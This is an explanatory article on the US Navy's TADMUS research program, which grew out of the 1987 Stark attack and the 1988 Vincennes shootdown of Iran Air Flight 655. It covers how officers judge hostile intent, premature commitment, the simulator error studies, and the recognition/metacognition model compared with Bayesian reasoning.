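# The US Navy's TADMUS program and training against premature judgments of hostile intent

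## The Stark and Vincennes incidents, 1987–1988

Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) was a US Navy research program on how officers aboard a warship judge whether an unidentified aircraft means to attack. The Navy began it after the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Its researchers produced a model of how experienced officers think under time pressure, a short training course, and prototype displays. A similar problem now arises when software proposes targets that a person must approve or reject.

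Two incidents in the Persian Gulf, less than fourteen months apart, defined the problem for the Navy. In May 1987 the frigate Stark failed to defend itself against an attacking Iraqi aircraft, and in July 1988 the Vincennes shot down an aircraft that posed no threat.

### Inside the combat center

A warship's crew directs its sensors and weapons from the combat information center, or combat center, a darkened room of consoles and large screens. The commanding officer (CO) decides whether to fire. The tactical action officer (TAO) directs the room and may also have authority to release weapons, as the TAO did on the Vincennes. Junior officers and petty officers watch the consoles and report over headsets, and the CO gets much of his information about an aircraft from these spoken reports.

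Each aircraft or vessel that the sensors follow is called a track and has its own track number. An operator who selects a track can read its range, course, speed and altitude on a small readout. Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, noted that the large screens in front of the Vincennes's captain could not show altitude in real time. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, somebody had to compare successive altitude readings on a console.

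Radar shows where a track is and how it moves, but the Vincennes's operators could not tell from it even how big the aircraft was. Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps identify an aircraft. The ship sends a radio challenge, and a transponder in the aircraft replies with a code in one of several modes. Mode II indicates a military aircraft, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. But a warplane can send a civilian code or stay silent, and the Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American ships in April 1988 sent no code all day.

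Rules of engagement are the orders that define when a commander may use force. In the Gulf in 1988, they required positive identification before a ship fired, unless the aircraft had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. Sensors can't measure intent, so officers have to infer it from course, speed, altitude, radio silence and recent intelligence. Captains also had supplementary guidance that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. This made intent harder to infer, because normal behavior did little to show that a craft was harmless.

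### The Stark, 17 May 1987

The Stark was on station in international waters during the Iran-Iraq War. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an American radar plane warned the ship at 20:00 local time that an Iraqi Mirage fighter was approaching. Two Iraqi missiles struck the ship that evening, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21, according to Crane (2019), *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*. *Nobody Agrees What Attacked the Stark*, a weaker source because it comes from MiGFlug's company blog, reports that the aircraft launched the first missile at 21:07 and that the ship made its first radio challenge a minute later. If those times are right, the ship was warned more than an hour before the first launch.

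Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who investigated for the Navy, concluded that the Stark's combat system, properly used, could have defended the ship without it having to take the first hit, and his investigators charged the captain with "laxness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The captain and the weapons officer accepted accountability for the ship's "lack of readiness", the paper reported in *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The House Armed Services Committee ran its own inquiry but interviewed only enlisted sailors, so the U.S. Naval Institute account treats the Navy's investigation as more authoritative.

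The Navy's commanders then received revised rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that under the revised rules captains did not have to wait to be shot at and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. Captains therefore needed less evidence before firing. This made a failure like the Stark's less likely, but it also made firing on harmless traffic more likely unless crews got better at telling it from attackers.

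### The Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a new radar and computer system that could follow many tracks at once. Its crew had reasons to expect an attack. On 25 June, Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. Fogarty found that American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges to aircraft in the previous month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Those figures are a poor guide to overall traffic, because they cover only aircraft that a ship had already thought worth challenging. Ten civilian flights were due out of Bandar Abbas that Sunday, while there had been about one F-14 patrol a day in the week before.

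At 06:43 (all times are UTC) the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats, one group of which had shot at the Vincennes's helicopter. The gunfight was still going on when the airliner appeared.

Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 06:47, 27 minutes late. The Vincennes's radar picked it up almost at once, 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labeled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track out of Iran. The petty officer in charge of identification checked the list of commercial flights. Radio warnings began at 06:49. Around 06:50 the petty officer read a Mode II code on his IFF equipment that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and he reported a possible F-14 on the internal circuit. In the same minute one of the ship's two guns jammed. The tactical action officer put the rudder hard over at 30 knots to bring the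 other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

At 06:51 the captain's chief adviser on air warfare told the task force commander by radio that an F-14 was closing and that the ship would engage it at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed but ordered a warning first. One officer jumped up and called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard.

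The aircraft came within 20 miles at 06:52 and Rogers held his fire, partly because his crew had detected no radar emissions from it. During the next minute, he received reports that it was losing altitude and gaining speed. He turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles away.

### The tapes against the crew's reports

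Aegis recorded its data and the operators' button presses, and Navy analysts took the tapes apart second by second. On the tapes, Flight 655 climbs without interruption from takeoff to impact, inside its assigned air corridor, and answers only in Mode III with a civilian code. Testimony from the frigate Sides, nearby, supports the recording. Here is how the recorded altitudes compare with what men on the Vincennes later told Fogarty:

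| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude as crew members recalled it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 20 miles | 8,400 feet, rising to about 10,000 | 12,000 feet, then falling |
| 15 miles | about 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one man), 7,700 feet (another) |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet, with several men recalling a descent |

The false military code may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The identification equipment picked up replies from a set distance, which did not automatically follow the selected track. The petty officer left that distance set near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, and atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far.

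The reported descent is harder to explain. Its main source was the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed data on air tracks to the command group. He reported range and altitude at every break on the circuit, and toward the end he was shouting. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, pointed out in his endorsement that the coordinator's own readout must have shown a steady climb. Three others supported the coordinator's account, but Crowe doubted that they had reached the same conclusion independently. The adviser passed the report to Rogers without looking at the readout on the console in front of him. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

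Because the tapes did not match the testimony, Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their analysis, he wrote that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". He called the coordinator's behavior "scenario fulfillment". Once the coordinator believed that the track was an F-14, he seems to have unknowingly made the incoming data fit the attack he expected.

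The specialists made this diagnosis after the hearings had ended, and Fogarty also left open a more mundane explanation. The coordinator may have read out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes, or he may have swapped the two figures himself. On a noisy circuit, "eleven, ten, nine" could be miles or thousands of feet. Several men also recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile struck. Some of the testimony may therefore describe what the men saw after the shot rather than what they believed before it.

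The errors persisted after the engagement. The ship's written report that afternoon still described an F-14 descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots, although the tapes showed the airliner flying at about 380 knots. In his first public account, Crowe wrongly said the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared these claims with the investigation's findings.

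### Premature commitment

An assessment is an officer's current conclusion about what a track is and what it intends. Premature commitment means settling on one assessment early and interpreting later evidence to fit it, despite having time to check. An officer who fires within seconds because the ship cannot survive a longer wait has not committed prematurely, and the decision may be justified even if the target turns out to be harmless. An officer can also commit prematurely and be right by luck, so the outcome alone does not show whether a commitment was premature.

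On the Vincennes the answer depends on whose decision one examines. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, by Fogarty's reckoning, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. Crist put his real window, once the aircraft was near ten miles, at under a minute. He had also let it pass the range at which he had said he would shoot, which is not how a man behaves who has stopped looking for other evidence. I would not rest the concept on his case. The adviser's is much clearer. A glance at his own console would have contradicted the report of a descent, and a glance takes a second or two. (TADMUS researchers later proposed a rule for judging when such a pause is affordable.)

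The senior officers disagreed about whether the glance would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one report decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Fogarty's view was closer to Crist's. He thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's computers.

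Crowe told a news conference that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to show that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. By that standard, the aircraft was presumed hostile until proven otherwise, and it is hard to see how an airliner that was not answering the radio could have proved otherwise, short of turning away. If so, the error began with the rules and the tactical situation, before anyone misread a number.

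### Psychology or command

The Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on the shootdown, and much of the early analysis concentrated on stress. Other analysts have blamed an overly aggressive captain, or the way the Navy had organized the ship and its mission. The investigation contains some support for both explanations. Rogers had taken his ship toward the gunboats at high speed, and it entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. He had also rearranged his combat center for the Gulf. He made his most trusted air-warfare officer his adviser, but the officer also had to talk on the task force radio, which Fogarty thought weakened his ability to assess the track for himself. The post of anti-air warfare coordinator, which would normally have provided a second check, went to an inexperienced officer. The tapes show that he failed to complete the authorization sequence while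 a missile operator pressed the same request button more than twenty times.

Fogarty nevertheless found no negligent or culpable conduct, and Crist considered the rearrangement a sound tactical decision whose effects Rogers could not have foreseen. The Secretary of Defense withdrew the one administrative censure Crist had issued. Crowe did ask for changes to the Aegis displays so that a captain could pick out crucial information and see whether a track was ascending or descending.

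The closest comparison is the frigate Sides, whose captain watched the same track and heard the Vincennes identify it as an F-14. He judged it no threat to his own ship because its course would not bring it close, it emitted no radar signals, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had ended without incident. He was right about its intent and did not need to settle what the aircraft was to reach that conclusion. Two of his crew thought it was an airliner and recalled telling their TAO, who did not remember hearing it. The comparison is imperfect because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying toward it.

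## The research program and what it found about officers, 1989–1996

The Vincennes and the Sides tracked the same airliner from different positions, so comparing the two ships could not show how much of the error came from the officers' judgment. To find out, researchers had to show many officers the same ambiguous track. Five psychologists from the American Psychological Association told Congress that "predictable failings of human judgment under intense stress", compounded by complex technology, had contributed to the shootdown, as Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly recount in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (1996). If the failings were predictable, researchers might be able to reproduce them in a laboratory.

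### Sponsor, laboratories and dates

The Office of Naval Technology sponsored TADMUS at first, and the Office of Naval Research had taken over by 1993. The Naval Ocean Systems Center in San Diego developed the program's displays, and the Naval Training Systems Center in Orlando developed its training.

Riffenburgh's *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study Initial Design* (1991) laid out the first experiments. Researchers in San Diego would define the officers' task and measure their ordinary performance, and researchers in Orlando would then choose stressors and repeat the measurements under them. Riffenburgh also noted that, despite a common misunderstanding of the program's name, the researchers wanted to help officers decide well in situations that happened to be stressful, not to reduce the stress.

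Riffenburgh worked from a program plan for fiscal year 1990, which began in October 1989. The end date is less certain. The program's summary volume, *Making decisions under stress*, describes it as a seven-year project. But in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith wrote of its "first seven years" and planned another round of research as its "last thrust". The whole program therefore probably lasted about nine years.

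### The simulator

The Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams (DEFTT) simulated the combat center of an Aegis cruiser on networked personal computers. The researchers adapted an existing Navy trainer for antisubmarine warfare because the schedule was tight, as Hutchins and Duffy explained in *Decision Making Evaluation Facility for Tactical Teams* (1992). DEFTT had one station each for the CO, the TAO, the anti-air warfare coordinator, the tactical information coordinator, the identification supervisor and the electronic warfare supervisor, who watches for other craft's radar signals.

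An experiment director in a separate room controlled up to 150 moving aircraft and vessels and could respond to what the team did. Assistants played the battle group commander or a foreign pilot on the circuits. The computers logged what each operator did, and a recorder captured each voice channel separately, so researchers could compare what an officer said about a track with what the track was doing. Navy analysts had made the same comparison using the Vincennes's tapes, but only for one crew on one morning.

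*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes how the scenarios varied in workload and ambiguity. Workload depended on how much background traffic there was, how many tracks deserved attention, and how many of those were critical. In the real Gulf, 120 to 180 background tracks at once was not unusual. The scenarios were ambiguous partly because countries that began as friendly had reasons to change sides. Friendly, neutral and hostile forces also used some of the same systems, so identifying an aircraft's type did not establish whose it was.

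In one scenario from Riffenburgh's design, the team's ship is escorting the USS La Salle when an aircraft emerges from behind Iran's central mountains. It flies erratically at 8,000 feet, on a course passing within about five nautical miles of the La Salle, and does not answer challenges. The team then picks up a distress call from a pilot who claims to be an Iraqi escaping internment in Iran. The team's last chance to react comes when the aircraft is 32 miles away, has descended to 5,000 feet, and is heading toward the La Salle at 400 knots.

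The scenarios ended with the aircraft flying away, as most real ones do, so the researchers could not score a team by the outcome. They had to score the steps by which it reached its decisions. Riffenburgh proposed that a group of experienced officers first go through each scenario and agree on a value for every interpretation and action available at each decision point. The values would reflect what trained officers typically do. That standard is reasonable where no correct answer exists, but it can't expose a mistake that experienced officers share.

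### Two theories of judgment

In classical decision theory, the decision maker lists the options, rates each one on every relevant dimension, weights the dimensions by importance, and picks the option with the highest total. An officer with three minutes and a dozen tracks has no time for this. In the 1980s some psychologists began to study how experienced people decide in their ordinary work, an approach known as naturalistic decision making. Researchers had developed at least nine models in parallel by the field's first conference in 1989, according to Klein (2008), who devised one of them. TADMUS mainly used two of these models.

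In Klein's model, recognition-primed decision making, an officer compares the features of the present situation with those of situations he has met before. The TADMUS researchers called this comparison "feature matching". A good match brings to mind plausible goals, cues to watch, expectations of what should happen next, and an action that has worked in similar cases. In a simple case he takes that action, but in a harder one he first imagines carrying it out and modifies it if he foresees a problem. He considers the next most typical action only if he has to reject the first, so he never needs to rank a list of options.

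A match can be hard to find. Hutchins and colleagues note that officers generally do not consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet a threat and are more concerned about one below 10,000. Many aircraft fly between those altitudes, as Flight 655 did when the missiles hit it. About twelve variables bear on a track's identity and intent, and two or three are rarely enough to determine them. A pilot may slow down at low altitude to aim better or for some harmless reason.

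Explanation-based reasoning describes how people handle complex, incomplete or contradictory evidence. The idea comes from Pennington and Hastie's research on jurors, who organize testimony into a story linked by causes and intentions, then choose the verdict that best matches it. A juror's confidence depends on how much of the evidence the story covers, how coherent it is, how closely it fits the verdict, and whether a rival story is available.

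An officer could treat the aircraft near the La Salle in the same way. The pilot may be a defector who made a genuine distress call and is descending toward the ship, possibly because he needs help. He may also be an attacker who faked the call and is descending to where he can launch a weapon. Both stories explain the evidence so far, so the officer would need another fact to choose between them.

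Either way of thinking could lead to premature commitment. An officer who has matched a track to the wrong pattern will watch for the wrong cues, and an officer who has built a story can usually explain away a fact that doesn't fit it. How often this happens, and whether officers catch it, are empirical questions.

### Interviews about real incidents

*Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996) is an interview study of command-level decisions in Aegis combat centers. Hutchins and colleagues report that its analysts identified 183 decisions in 14 real incidents. Of these, 103 were assessments of the situation and 80 were choices of action. The analysts then coded how the officers had reached these decisions.

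*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers relied on feature matching in 87% of the "information transactions" involved in assessing a situation and on story generation in 12%. The officers chose 94% of their actions by recognizing a tactic that applied under the rules of engagement. For the other 6%, they worked out a more general strategy from past experience. Hutchins and colleagues give slightly different figures for the same research and count whole assessments instead of information transactions. By their count, officers built stories in 13% of assessments (about 13 of 103) and chose 95% of their actions by recognition.

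These percentages show how often officers used each method, but not how often it led them to the right assessment. They also depend on what officers remembered, and an officer who recalls recognizing a threat at once may have hesitated. The decisions also varied in importance. Officers intended only 20 of the 80 actions as a final response to the incident. They took 14 to get more information, 22 to manage resources and 24 to improve their tactical position. Stories may be rare because most assessments are easy, but they could still be decisive in the few ambiguous cases, where a ship might shoot down an airliner.

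### Errors in the simulator

Hutchins and Kowalski ran ten pilot teams through three scenarios each. An experienced observer watched each run and reported on the team's performance, much as the Navy does in training, and the researchers tallied 148 errors from these reports. Some of the categories bear directly on haste and checking:

| Error in the pilot runs | Count |
|---|---|
| Lost the tactical picture | 33 |
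| Did not act on communications within the team | 21 |
| Slow to detect or respond to an important track | 15 |
| Late with standard warnings | 10 |
| Did not verify a reported track | 6 |
| Issued warnings prematurely | 2 |

The Navy had started the program because a ship fired on a harmless aircraft, but these teams were late far more often than early. The tally has no category for keeping a first assessment too long. The closest is failure to verify a reported track, with only six errors. The largest count, 33, also calls for some caution because 18 of those cases came from a single scenario.

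Hutchins and Kowalski also noticed that only one team turned its ship to see whether an aircraft would turn to keep pointing at it, which would be evidence of intent. A few teams illuminated an aircraft with fire-control radar, but mostly because they were about to shoot, and seldom to see how the pilot would react. The researchers didn't think they could mark a team down for omitting any one of these tests, but a ship was supposed to do everything possible to establish intent before firing, and most teams left several options unused.

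In the pilot runs, some junior team members passed information late or garbled it, which affected the decisions of the CO and TAO. For the main baseline runs, the researchers therefore filled the four junior stations with Navy personnel who were working for them. Six pairs of experienced officers, each a CO and a TAO, then went through four scenarios, each lasting about 25 minutes and containing 11 to 14 tracks of interest.

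This time the researchers counted only errors that could lead to deaths or serious political embarrassment. Hutchins and colleagues report a mean of 14 across the six teams and four scenarios, with a range from nine to 22. The officers carried out only half of the actions that the rules of engagement required. Three Navy experts agreed closely on how the error counts ranked (Kendall's W, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.93), so the scores do not seem to depend much on the rater.

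Most of the errors were omissions, such as doing nothing while an approaching aircraft came within range to launch its weapon. Hutchins and colleagues attributed some other errors to a loss of situation awareness, meaning that the officers no longer had an accurate picture of events. Incorrect warnings made up 29% of this group and incorrect engagements 3%. The two incorrect engagements, both of Mirage fighters, counted as errors because the officers had skipped required steps, not necessarily because they should have held their fire. Nobody in these runs shot at an airliner, so the results can't be used to estimate how often experienced officers would repeat what happened on the Vincennes.

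Many of the mistakes were failures of memory. Morrison and colleagues report that officers mixed up track 7003 with track 7033. They remembered climbing aircraft as descending, or the reverse, and attributed one track's actions to another. In one pilot scenario, team members repeatedly used a neutral aircraft's number for a hostile one, including when they gave orders about the possible threat.

The displays of the time made such slips likely. To see that track 7022 was descending, an officer had to remember that it had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier and subtract its present altitude of 10,000, perhaps while following two or three other tracks. This gives some support to the more mundane explanations of the false descent report on the Vincennes, because an experienced officer can get an altitude trend backwards without any unconscious wish to see an attack.

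Morrison and colleagues attribute other errors to bias. Some officers held on to their first assessment of a threat throughout a scenario, regardless of new information. Others judged a track by old intelligence or by its resemblance to a different track. Holding on to a first assessment is very close to premature commitment, and these cases are the program's most direct observation of that problem in experienced officers. But Morrison and colleagues don't report how many there were, and an observer could not tell an officer who explained away new data from one who never noticed it or forgot it.

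They also write that time pressure and ambiguity made such biases worse. That may well be true, but the baseline figures in Hutchins and colleagues' paper can't confirm it, because they combine results from four demanding scenarios, with no easy one for comparison.

### First evidence or latest evidence

Giving officers the same evidence in different orders is a cleaner test for bias, because the order should not change their final judgment if they weigh the evidence only by its content. The baseline researchers had varied workload and ambiguity, not order. But Hutchins and Duffy had planned research on whether trained naval personnel show the judgment biases known from other studies, and they suggested that confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, may have affected the crew of the Vincennes.

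Experimenters at Fort Bliss, Texas, used Patriot simulators to present the same information in different orders to officers who operated the air-defense missiles. Under certain conditions, the order changed the officers' identifications and engagement actions, despite their training and experience.

But an order effect can come from either clinging to the first evidence or overweighting the latest. Suppose one officer learns that an aircraft is descending toward the ship and then that it is sending a civilian code, while another learns the same facts in reverse order. The first officer will end up more suspicious than the second if both cling to the first evidence, and less suspicious if both overweight the latest. An order effect alone therefore does not confirm the baseline observation that officers hold on to their first assessments.

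The Vincennes shootdown could be an example of either error. The petty officer who relayed the track data seems to have clung to the early report of an F-14, while Captain Rogers may have given too much weight to the last report of a descent. Advice to give new reports more weight would have helped the petty officer, but it might have made Rogers more likely to fire.

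## The recognition/metacognition model, 1993–1996

To avoid both errors, an officer has to judge whether each report supports the conclusion he draws from it, rather than always favoring early reports or always favoring late ones. Marvin Cohen and Jared Freeman, researchers at the Virginia company Cognitive Technologies, believed that experienced officers already do this when they have time. They developed their account, the recognition/metacognition (R/M) model, in stages from 1993. *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Wolf, 1996) illustrated the model with naval decisions, and *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) described it at greater length.

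Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. A skilled reader does this when he notices that a paragraph contradicts an earlier one and turns back to see which he misread. *Training Metacognitive Skills for Situation Assessment*, a June 1994 conference paper by Freeman and Cohen, describes similar behavior in physics experts, who redraw an unfamiliar problem until they recognize it and then check their answer, for instance by asking whether the forces balance.

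The naval evidence comes from the interviews that Kaempf and colleagues analyzed. Cohen and his coauthors chose nine incidents in which officers had to decide, outside declared hostilities, whether to fire on a contact of unknown intent. The naval interviewees were all on active duty, so the sample probably leaves out officers whose mistakes had ended their careers. Freeman and Cohen also interviewed 33 Army majors and lieutenant colonels about battlefield assessments.

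### Recognition, critiquing and correcting

Suppose an aircraft appears on radar at high speed and low altitude, heading for an American ship from an unfriendly country. An experienced officer recognizes an attack. If time allows, he then separates what he has observed (speed, altitude and heading) from what he has inferred (the pilot's intent and what the pilot will do next). Cohen and colleagues call each link between evidence and a conclusion an argument, and they call the search for weak arguments critiquing. It can turn up three kinds of uncertainty:

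- **Incompleteness.** The evidence supports neither side of the question. The way a track moves may suggest a military aircraft without indicating whether the pilot is hostile.
- **Conflict.** Some evidence supports the conclusion and some counts against it. A track may be heading for the ship, which suggests an attack, but flying slowly, which suggests a routine patrol.
- **Unreliability.** The evidence supports the conclusion only if some unexamined assumption is true. A turn toward the ship suggests an attack, but the aircraft may be too far away for the pilot to have detected the ship.

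In correcting, the officer tries to fix the flaws he found while critiquing. He can collect more data, or shift his attention to another part of the problem in the hope of remembering something useful. He can also change an assumption by treating an uncertain belief as true or false and working out what would follow.

Correcting one problem often exposes another. The officer watching the supposed defector near the La Salle, for example, might know of no reason for an attack that day. He could fill this gap by assuming that Iran had ordered a surprise raid. But a pilot on a surprise raid would hardly draw attention to himself with a distress call, so the officer would now have a conflict. To resolve it, he might ask whether the call came from that aircraft.

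Cohen and colleagues thought that proficient people tend to look for gaps first, then conflicts, then unreliable assumptions. They offered this order tentatively, and Freeman and Cohen's earlier flow chart puts conflicts first and gaps last. Other categories are also plausible. Lipshitz and Strauss (1997), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, analyzed 102 self-reports of decisions and found inadequate understanding, incomplete information, and alternatives that the decision maker could not tell apart. Of these, only incomplete information clearly matches one of Cohen's categories, gaps. The decision makers in their study also sometimes coped by suppressing uncertainty, which is closer to what seems to have happened on the *Vincennes* than anything in the R/M model's account of skilled thinking.

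An officer who finds evidence that conflicts with his assessment does not have to give the assessment up. Cohen and colleagues argue that in ambiguous situations almost every assessment conflicts with some of the evidence, even though one of them must be true. They therefore want the officer to look for an explanation of the conflict and judge whether the explanation is believable. This is uncomfortably close to premature commitment. The petty officer on the Vincennes who wrongly reported that the airliner was descending also seems to have made the data fit an attack, though apparently without knowing it. An officer following the model, however, knows what he has assumed and can abandon the assessment when the assumptions become too far-fetched, although the model has no rule for how many assumptions are too many.

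### The quick test

Critiquing takes time that an officer under attack may not have, so the model includes a "quick test" for whether to keep thinking. In Freeman and Cohen's version, the officer asks whether he has time before he must commit himself, whether a mistake would have serious consequences, and whether the situation is unfamiliar or his assessment has some specific problem. If all three answers are yes, he holds back his first response and examines it. Otherwise, he acts. He repeats the test as he examines the response, and stops to act once any answer is no.

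Cohen and colleagues later described the test as a balance among the same three considerations, which could change the decision in a close case. An officer who treats the questions as pass or fail will fire once delay becomes risky, while one who weighs them might accept a few more seconds of risk because the aircraft could be an airliner. Cohen and colleagues still held that nobody should accept extreme risk to his own ship to avoid engaging a track.

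The captain's adviser on the Vincennes would have met all three conditions. He had the second or two he needed to look at his console, and a mistake could kill a planeload of people. There was also contrary evidence, because the crew had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft and another officer had called out that it might be commercial. But the test only helps an officer who notices that something is wrong. The adviser trusted the men reporting to him, and he may never have felt the doubt that would have made him check.

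The interviews suggested that officers apply these criteria differently as they gain experience. Cohen and colleagues also found that they consider different evidence:

| Judgment | Less experienced officers | More experienced officers |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Go by the official range of the enemy's weapons, and stop thinking once the ship is inside it | Ask at what range this enemy has fired in the past, how good the visibility is, and what the pilot must do before launching |
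| Cost of an error | Think mainly of saving the ship and destroying hostile craft | Give more weight to longer-term costs, such as an international incident or damage to their own careers |
| Typicality | May infer an attack because a track doesn't fit a routine patrol and partly fits an attack | Notice that the track fits the attack pattern badly too, perhaps because another ship would be a better target |
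| Evidence considered | Often only speed, altitude, range and heading | Also the enemy's motives, opportunities and capabilities, and what should happen next |

Experienced officers also gained time by deciding in advance which action by the pilot would make them fire, and by planning the ship's response so that it would be faster.

These contrasts are plausible, but Cohen and colleagues don't report how many officers showed each one. They also compare officers by experience, which is not the same as accuracy. A more generous estimate of the available time is useful when an aircraft is harmless, but it is dangerous when the aircraft is attacking. The crew of the Stark waited too long despite an early warning. If an enemy fires from farther away than ever before, the experienced officer's estimate will be wrong and the official range may be right.

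Career concerns could also push an officer either to fire or to hold fire. The Stark's captain lost his career after failing to defend his ship, while the Secretary of Defense withdrew the only censure that followed the Vincennes shootdown. An ambitious officer comparing the two cases might have concluded that firing was safer for his career.

### The slow aircraft from Iran

In one of the incidents, an aircraft approached an Aegis cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low on a straight course. It sent out no radar signals and did not answer IFF challenges. The anti-air warfare coordinator saw that everything about it except its slow speed suggested an attack.

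He could think of an innocent explanation for some of this. Friendly pilots sometimes switched off their transponders before flying near hostile territory and forgot to switch them back on when they left. Instead of settling on that explanation, he made himself assume that the aircraft was hostile and tried to explain how a hostile pilot might behave this way.

He first thought the pilot was flying slowly to look for a target by eye. But a pilot doing that would fly a search pattern, and this one was flying straight. The coordinator then wondered whether intelligence from shore had told the pilot where the cruiser was. That didn't fit well either, because the aircraft was not heading directly for the ship. Perhaps the pilot was searching electronically, but then the cruiser would have picked up his radar.

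The coordinator's only remaining explanation was that the pilot meant to fire without knowing where his target was. He could not test this idea and thought it unlikely ("I can't imagine him shooting blind"), although he recalled that the Iranians had once done it. He had now tried four explanations in which the aircraft was hostile and believed none of them. He therefore delayed engagement, but in case he was wrong, he warned the aircraft by illuminating it with fire-control radar. The pilot immediately switched on his transponder and gave a friendly reply.

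In the model's terms, the slow speed was a conflict, and each explanation was an assumption that would resolve it. The coordinator checked three of these assumptions against what he could already see, which required no new equipment and probably little time. The radar warning was preparation for an attack, but it also produced new evidence. Few of the pilot teams in the TADMUS simulator had used fire-control radar this way.

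The coordinator's reasoning had gaps. Intelligence from shore might explain how the pilot could find the ship, but not why he was flying slowly. All four explanations concern how an attacker would locate a target, and none covers a suicide attack in a light aircraft, which might well be slow, low and silent. The indirect course counted against a suicide attack too, but the coordinator doesn't seem to have considered the possibility.

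The friendly reply doesn't show that the method works either. An officer who assumed that all slow aircraft were harmless would have reached the right answer sooner. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, notes the same difficulty in judging generals, since one who expected to win and then lost may have judged badly or just been unlucky. The standard solution is to evaluate many judgments together, but the nine incidents were chosen to illustrate a way of thinking, so they can't be used that way.

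### The case against Bayesian decision theory

Bayesian probability theory is another way to handle the same evidence. An officer starts with a prior, his estimate of the chance that an aircraft is hostile before he sees new evidence. He then estimates how likely that evidence would be from a hostile aircraft and from a harmless one. The ratio of these likelihoods determines how far he should revise the prior to get the new estimate, called the posterior. Decision theory combines the posterior with the value of each possible outcome to choose an action.

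In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993) had already published a chapter, by Beach and Lipshitz, rejecting classical decision theory as a standard for most human decisions. Cohen and Freeman (1996), in *Thinking Naturally about Uncertainty*, made a related case against Bayesian models, and Cohen and colleagues repeated it two years later. They had three main objections:

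1. An officer using the theory has to specify every hypothesis and every relevant observation at the start, but in practice he discovers new ones as he works.
2. The theory reduces gaps, conflicts and unreliable assumptions to a single measure, probability, although experienced officers treat them as different problems to solve.
3. The result is an average, such as a 70% chance of hostile intent, and nobody can visualize or plan for an average.

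Their own example of an unreliable argument is a good test of the second objection. In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, the prior probability that an aircraft is hostile is 5%. If it is hostile and its pilot can detect the ship, the probability that he will turn toward the ship is 60%. In every other case, the probability of a turn is 10%.

Now suppose the officer thinks it 90% likely that the pilot can detect the ship. The probability of a turn by a hostile aircraft is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.55. After seeing the turn, the officer should put the chance of hostile intent at (0.05 × 0.55) ÷ (0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.1), which is about 22%. The answer changes with his confidence in the assumption:

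| Chance that the pilot can detect the ship | Probability of a turn if the aircraft is hostile | Chance of hostile intent after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.55 | 22% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 10% |
| 0% | 0.10 | 5% |

In the last row, the turn is equally likely from a hostile and a harmless aircraft, so the officer learns nothing from it. Cohen and colleagues likewise note that support may vanish once an officer examines the premises it rests on. Probability can therefore represent an unreliable assumption. The calculation also shows whether the assumption is worth checking. In the 20% case, an officer should raise his estimate from 10% to 24% if he discovers that the pilot can detect the ship, and lower it to 5% if he discovers that the pilot cannot.

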